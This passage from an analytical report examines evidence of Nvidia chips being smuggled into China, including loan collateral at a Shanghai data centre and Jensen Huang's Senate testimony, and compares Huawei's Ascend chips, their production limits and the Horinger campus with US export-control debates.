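Reuters had published a more specific case three days earlier. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a Chinese university with close ties to the People's Liberation Army bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US export blacklist. The records are stronger evidence than a plan, but they concern a university, not one of the hubs' data centres.

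Market figures also suggest that Nvidia's hardware kept arriving in China. The research firm IDC estimated that Nvidia still accounted for 34% of AI accelerator shipments there in the first half of 2026. Nvidia said in August that it was effectively excluded from the country's data-centre market, but both claims could be true because Nvidia was describing its own ability to compete and sell there. Reuters cautioned that neither claim establishes how the hardware in its review reached Chinese users.

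### A serial number in Shanghai

The best evidence placing specific restricted chips at a specific site comes from loan paperwork. Two Chinese companies installed Blackwell hardware at a Shanghai data centre called the Yangtze River Delta Project, according to a Bloomberg investigation in The Business Times, *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The site has ties to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that Alice Huang founded. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed, which denies illegally diverting chips to China.

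One of the two companies, Shanghai Shuoyao, offered a GB300 NVL72 as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan ($14 million). The machine is a rack about two metres tall that holds 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said such machines were too big to smuggle. The loan documents, submitted to Chinese regulators in November 2026, included the rack's serial number.

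Bloomberg's reporters entered that number in a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). Gigabyte declined to say who first bought the rack, and it is unclear how it reached China. Shuoyao called its ties to Megaspeed "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025 from a leasing firm owned by a Shanghai government agency. When it took the loan, it listed 32 servers with H200s and a GB200 server, which also uses Blackwell chips, at the same site. A state-owned lender was helping to finance restricted American chips at about the time Beijing was reportedly barring them from state-funded projects.

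The warranty record confirms that the rack exists, but the evidence for its location is what the borrower told its lender. A borrower could lie, although a bank has good reason to check $14 million of collateral. The filings are also much stronger evidence than an investment plan, because they describe machines the companies already had.

Shanghai belongs to the Yangtze River Delta hub, but the hub's designated cluster covers only part of the city, and the data centre's name is not proof that it is inside the cluster. The installation is small. The 32 H200 servers hold 256 chips if each has the usual eight, and the GB300 rack adds roughly 180 H100-equivalents if each of its chips equals 2.5 H100s, ChinaTalk's figure for the B200. Excluding the GB200 server, the total is about 440 H100-equivalents, or 0.3% of Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus at Horinger.

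### Nvidia's change of position

In May 2025 Jensen Huang said that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. A few weeks later Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of BIS, said that smuggling was clearly happening. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that smugglers were getting Nvidia's advanced AI chips into China.

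This admission is stronger evidence than most statements about smuggling because it went against Nvidia's interests. But Huang gave no number of chips, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026), a Council on Foreign Relations interview with McGuire, who now works at the Council. Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and McGuire called the answers "evasive and noncommittal".

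In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) also wrote that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to customers it thought were diverting them to China, and that he had not believed Megaspeed was doing so. McGuire pointed to reports that Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, which would suggest someone at the company had concerns by then. Investigators have not yet established what Nvidia knew.

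### How many chips came in illegally?

ChinaTalk has published the most useful estimate, which covers chips smuggled up to the end of 2025. For 2024 it relies on CNAS, a Washington think tank. For 2025 it uses a simulation that assigns a range of plausible values to each uncertain input, draws values at random 200,000 times and adds up the results.

| Period | Median, in H100-equivalents | 90% range |
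| --- | --- | --- |
| 2024 | 140,000 | 17,500 to 780,000 |
| 2025 | 312,000 | 176,000 to 565,000 |
| Both years | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |

The range for both years was found by adding the two lows and adding the two highs. Arithmetically, it is probably too wide, because both years are unlikely to fall at the same extreme. But the inputs are partly guesswork. The median for 2025 was 240,000 until news broke of an alleged plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China. Adding that one case raised the median to 312,000.

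I trust little more than the order of magnitude of these estimates. Even so, the low end of the combined range is nearly eight times the 25,000 chips that the former Biden officials suggested in July 2025, and the median for 2024 alone exceeds the 115,000 chips planned for Xinjiang and Qinghai. Smugglers may well have brought in enough chips to fill those data centres, but the investigators' other doubt remains, because nobody has shown that so many went to one place.

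If the median estimates are right, China obtained about as much computing power from smuggled chips as from legal foreign purchases. If Chinese-made chips add another 904,000 H100-equivalents, as ChinaTalk estimates, smuggled chips would make up about a quarter of the AI computing power inside the country. It is unclear how many of the smuggled chips work in large clusters, since Nvidia will not repair them and other engineers may not be able to.

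None of these estimates breaks the total down by province. The eight hubs hold most of China's AI computing capacity, so most smuggled chips would be in hub regions if their owners distributed them like other chips. But they may not have, because an owner of a few hundred restricted chips can put them in an ordinary building in Shanghai or Shenzhen, close to customers and engineers, and has little reason to move them to Gansu for cheaper electricity.

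## How far do Huawei's chips fall short, and what does that mean for a hub?

A hub that cannot get Nvidia chips will probably use Huawei's Ascend chips instead. Huawei's newest chip performs about half as many operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh as many 4-bit operations per second as Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip. Huawei also makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. This limits the hubs more than the chips' lower speed does, because they have the land and power to run large numbers of slower chips but cannot get enough of them.

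### Chip against chip

The table rates arithmetic speed by TPP, with the H100 set to 1. It also gives the speed at 4-bit precision, which only the newer chips support. The H100's price is its original retail price, and the other prices are estimates.

| Chip | Arithmetic speed (H100 = 1) | 4-bit speed (petaflops) | Memory (GB) | Memory speed (TB/s) | Approximate price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
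| Ascend 910C | 0.76 | Not supported | 128 | 3.2 | $26,000 |
| Ascend 950PR | 0.5 | 2 | 128 | 1.6 | Not published |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5 | 2 | 144 | 4 | $20,000 |
| H100 | 1 | Not supported | 80 | 3.35 | $44,000 |
| H200 | 1 | Not supported | 141 | 4.8 | Not published |
| B300 | 2.5 | 13.5 | 288 | 8 | $40,000 |

Nvidia's B300 is 6.75 times as fast as Huawei's 950DT at 4-bit arithmetic but has only twice the memory speed. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000, half the price of a B300. At that price, the B300 does 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar, and the two chips are equal in memory speed per dollar. If Huawei charged $30,000, the B300 would offer 50% more memory speed per dollar.

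Reading a long prompt ("prefill") depends mostly on a chip's arithmetic speed, while writing the answer piece by piece ("decode") depends more on its memory speed. Huawei built its two 950 models around this difference. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025), a speech by the company's rotating chairman, describes the 950PR as a chip for prefill and recommendation systems, and the 950DT as one for decode and training.

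Both 950s have a lower TPP than the older 910C. They add built-in support for 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers, which many AI developers now prefer, but they are slower than the 910C at 16-bit calculations.

The gap also widens in use. DeepSeek's researchers found that the 910C delivered about 60% of an H100's performance, against 76% on paper. Software probably explains part of the loss. Nvidia has refined CUDA for more than fifteen years, while developers often describe Huawei's CANN as unstable and poorly documented, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025). Huawei has sent teams of engineers to customers such as Baidu and Tencent to move their code to CANN. It also promised to open-source most of CANN by the end of 2025, which should let customers fix more faults themselves.

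### Why Huawei cannot make enough

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia but supply less than 4% as much computing power, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals.

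The first cause is the manufacturing process. Huawei depends on SMIC, which cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. SMIC's best process in mass production fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fits about 224 million with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips.

A designer can compensate by making the die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, larger. But a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects are scattered evenly, the share of working dies falls exponentially with area:

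share that work ≈ e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Huawei's 910C uses dies of roughly 665 square millimetres, and its 950 uses dies of 400 square millimetres. If 40% of the larger dies work, the same formula gives about 58% for the smaller ones. More of the smaller dies also fit on each wafer, so SMIC would get about 2.4 times as many working dies per wafer. The 40% is illustrative, though Blablová and Rahman cite reported SMIC yields below 50%, compared with 90% at TSMC. Yield is the most likely reason Huawei accepted a slower chip.

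Memory is a tighter limit than either. Each 910C needs about eight stacks of HBM, and China has only begun to make HBM in volume. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that Huawei had relied on foreign parts in 2024 and 2025. The company had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC in violation of US export controls, while Chinese buyers had collected 13 million foreign HBM stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of those stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 rule.

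Patel and colleagues expected this stockpile to run out and Ascend production to fall to about 300,000 in 2026. With unlimited HBM, they thought, Huawei could have made more than 5 million. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million is much higher than their forecast, mainly because Huawei found a way round the shortage:

- 750,000 are 950PRs, which Epoch AI thinks use slower memory closer to the kind in phones.
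- 430,000 are 910Cs with leftover or smuggled foreign HBM.
- 240,000 are 950DTs with Chinese HBM.
- 80,000 are 950DTs with smuggled HBM.

Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM. Epoch AI doubts this, partly because in a purported photograph the memory sits too far from the dies to be HBM. Either way, the memory is half as fast as the 910C's.

Only 320,000 of the 1.5 million chips are therefore 950DTs, the model Huawei recommends for training. This fits the reported waits of more than a year for the latest chips. The first cluster of 950DTs began running in November 2026 in a city on China's southern coast and is meant for foreign customers, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). A western hub is competing for these chips with clusters like this one.

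### Counting chips at Horinger from above

Huawei's own campus at Horinger gives the best view of what Ascend chips provide in practice. Huawei has not published how many chips the campus holds, but Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the number from satellite images for Epoch AI in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*.

Cottier and Bye began with the cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. The campus has three zones of almost identical three-storey buildings, but they left out those in the northern zone, which have few cooling towers. They estimated that the other four finished buildings could support 286 megawatts of IT power, based on the type, size and number of their cooling units.

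Epoch AI next looked for signs that the buildings were running. One satellite image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured ghost images around the fans, which appear when a fan moves while the satellite is taking the picture. Three of the four buildings showed signs of operation. The fourth had shown none, and Epoch AI expects it to start in late December.

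Not all racks are full, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) scales its figures by the area's reported occupancy rate of about 76%, which leaves 170 megawatts in the three running buildings.

Cottier and Bye worked out which chips were in the racks from estimates of what Huawei was selling at the time, allowing four months between sale and installation. Their result was about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, an older model. At 0.76 H100-equivalents each, the 910Cs come to about 80,000 H100-equivalents, and the 910Bs bring Epoch AI's total to 81,000.

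The estimate is quite uncertain, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The images support the power figure much better than the chip count, which assumes that Huawei filled its own buildings with the same mix of chips it was selling to others. Epoch AI lowered its central estimate from 89,000 in early November (*AI data centers updates*, 2026). Its separate projection for early 2028, which includes a building still under construction, also happens to be 141,000.

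The campus is very large by Chinese standards. Cottier and Bye searched the main hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed it, one in Ulanqab and Huawei's site in Wuhu. Yet the campus has only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee.

### What cheap power can and cannot fix

Horinger's 170 megawatts of IT power supply 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts each. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the Memphis site at 946 megawatts and 1,112,000 H100-equivalents, or about 0.85 kilowatts each, so Horinger uses about 2.5 times as much power for the same computing on paper. Both figures come from Epoch AI's cooling model, but a separate estimate gives a similar result. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) calculates that 16,000 Ascend chips would draw about 23 megawatts, which is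 1.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent if they are 910Cs.

Inner Mongolia's electricity is cheap enough to offset most of this. At Ulanqab's lowest price of about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's IT power for one H100-equivalent of Ascend chips costs roughly $950. A site like Colossus 2 would spend less for the same computing capacity only if it paid under 13 cents per kilowatt-hour, and local subsidies for domestic chips lower that threshold further.

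The chips themselves cost far more: enough 910Cs to equal one H100 cost around $34,000, against about $2,900 for three years of electricity.

Huawei also compensates by linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 910Cs across 16 racks so that they work as one machine, while Nvidia's usual rack links 72 chips. On paper, the Huawei system has about 290 H100-equivalents, against 180 for a rack of 72 B300s. But it uses more than five times as many chips and, on Cunningham's figures, needs about 550 kilowatts, while the Nvidia rack would need around 150 at Colossus 2's average.

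The links between the chips are good. Any chip in a CloudMatrix can send data to any other at 400 gigabytes per second without waiting for other traffic, compared with 900 in Nvidia's rack. Epoch AI considers Huawei most competitive in large systems, and customers have bought many of them. Huawei had deployed more than 300 by September 2025 and more than 1,000 a year later, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). Wallstreetcn's *华为全联接大会* (2026) instead attributes the figure of 1,000 to the newer 950 systems. TechNode's version is easier to believe, because the 950 machine that Huawei showed in July had 1,024 chips, and a thousand such machines would use almost all the 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make this year.

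The next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is designed for 8,192 chips. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of a coming Nvidia system, with 56.8 times as many processors. By Huawei's own numbers, each Ascend would have less than an eighth of the computing power of its Nvidia counterpart. At this size Huawei can no longer guarantee full speed between every pair of chips, so distant chips share links that may become congested. Supply also limits the plan, since all the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 would fill only 39 of these SuperPoDs.

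### Better at answering than at training

Cunningham estimates that one of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra chips does the work of about three 950DTs when running a finished model, and of eight to ten when training one. The two chips use roughly the same amount of energy per word generated. Horinger's poor efficiency is consistent with this, because it has mostly 910Cs, which use about three times as much energy per word as the 950DT. These are modelled figures, and few 950DTs are yet in service to check them against.

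Training is harder because one slow or broken machine can hold up thousands of others. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

Large training runs on Chinese chips are possible, however. Meituan, a food-delivery company, announced in 2026 that it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 domestic accelerators. It did not name the chip but disclosed that each had less memory than an H800, which rules out the 910C and the 950s and suggests something like the 910B. Cunningham finds the account technically plausible and estimates that the final run took about 33 days. The model is competent but behind the leading models. Only about 3% of its parameters are active at a time, so the run needed much less computing than the model's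 size suggests.

For a more demanding model on the scale of Moonshot's Kimi K3, Cunningham estimates that training would take 49 days on 50,000 950DTs and five days on the same number of Blackwell Ultras. A laboratory can wait 49 days for one run, but the final run may use a fifth or less of the computing a new model needs, and the experiments before it slow down just as much.

Ascend chips are worst at training, the AI work that best suits remote hubs. Data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, can answer users' questions instead, because data travels between Ulanqab and Beijing in under 5 milliseconds, according to Xinhua. Gansu and Ningxia are much farther from the eastern cities.

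DeepSeek seems to have made the same calculation. It plans to install at least 160,000 950DTs at a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia and use them only to run models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. Each chip is equivalent to about 0.5 H100s, so together they would supply 81,000 H100-equivalents, the same as Horinger today. They would draw 170 megawatts at Horinger's ratio of power to computing capacity, though Epoch AI's projection for a future 950DT building there implies closer to 290. Either would be a modest share of the gigawatt or so that DeepSeek intends the site to reach.

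The order equals half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei has other customers, so filling the order could take more than a year, according to 凤凰网's *国产替代NVIDIA加速！DeepSeek要打造最大昇腾集群* (2026). The order is still a plan, so it should not be counted in the region's capacity. DeepSeek has chosen not to train on these chips, which is consistent with the US official's allegation that the company trains on smuggled Blackwells in the same region.

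### What 363,000 petaflops might mean

Inner Mongolia's official total of 363,000 petaflops, like Qingyang's, has no stated precision, so it cannot be used to check any of these estimates. It would equal about 367,000 H100-equivalents if measured at 16 bits, 183,000 at 8 bits and 92,000 at 4 bits.

The mix of chips also makes regional capacity totals hard to interpret. A 950DT counts as 1 petaflop at 8 bits and 2 at 4 bits, while a 910C supports neither format in floating point and is usually rated at 16 bits. If each operator reports the highest figure for its own chips, the regional total combines figures for different precisions. A hub could then double its official capacity by changing the precision it reports, or appear to overtake a hub with 910Cs by installing 950DTs, even though each 950DT has less TPP than a 910C. Tao's national total for June 2025 is more useful because it specifies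 16-bit arithmetic, but it isn't broken down by region.

### Do the controls work?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations regards Huawei's difficulties as proof that export controls work. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written soon after President Trump agreed to H200 sales in December 2025, he calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI later reached nearly the same percentage with a lower chip count. McGuire also warned that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in one year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

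Later events have weakened one part of his argument. He thought Beijing was almost certainly refusing the weaker H20 as a negotiating tactic to get better chips, but after Washington offered better ones, Beijing held back a huge shipment of them.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that China is "right behind us", and those who share his view fear that the controls give Huawei a protected market. Nvidia would profit from looser rules, but others without that interest see the same effect. Kok and colleagues report that the November 2026 curbs are likely to turn domestic chips from a back-up plan into a priority for Chinese companies. Epoch AI also thinks that wider use could improve Huawei's software. Cunningham concludes that restrictions increasingly affect how Chinese companies design their models and clusters, and have less effect on whether they can build them.

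Much of this disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. The limits on selling Nvidia chips send customers to Huawei, while the limits on lithography machines and HBM stop Huawei from serving them. Buyers are already waiting more than a year, so extra demand can do little to raise Ascend output in the short run, and McGuire has the better case for 2026. Over a longer period, guaranteed customers give Chinese memory makers a reason to expand, which strengthens Nvidia's argument.

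In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to produce in 2028, so US officials could reasonably call the controls a success. But it would also be at least 13 times Huawei's 2026 output, which would matter much more to an operator in Horinger with empty racks.
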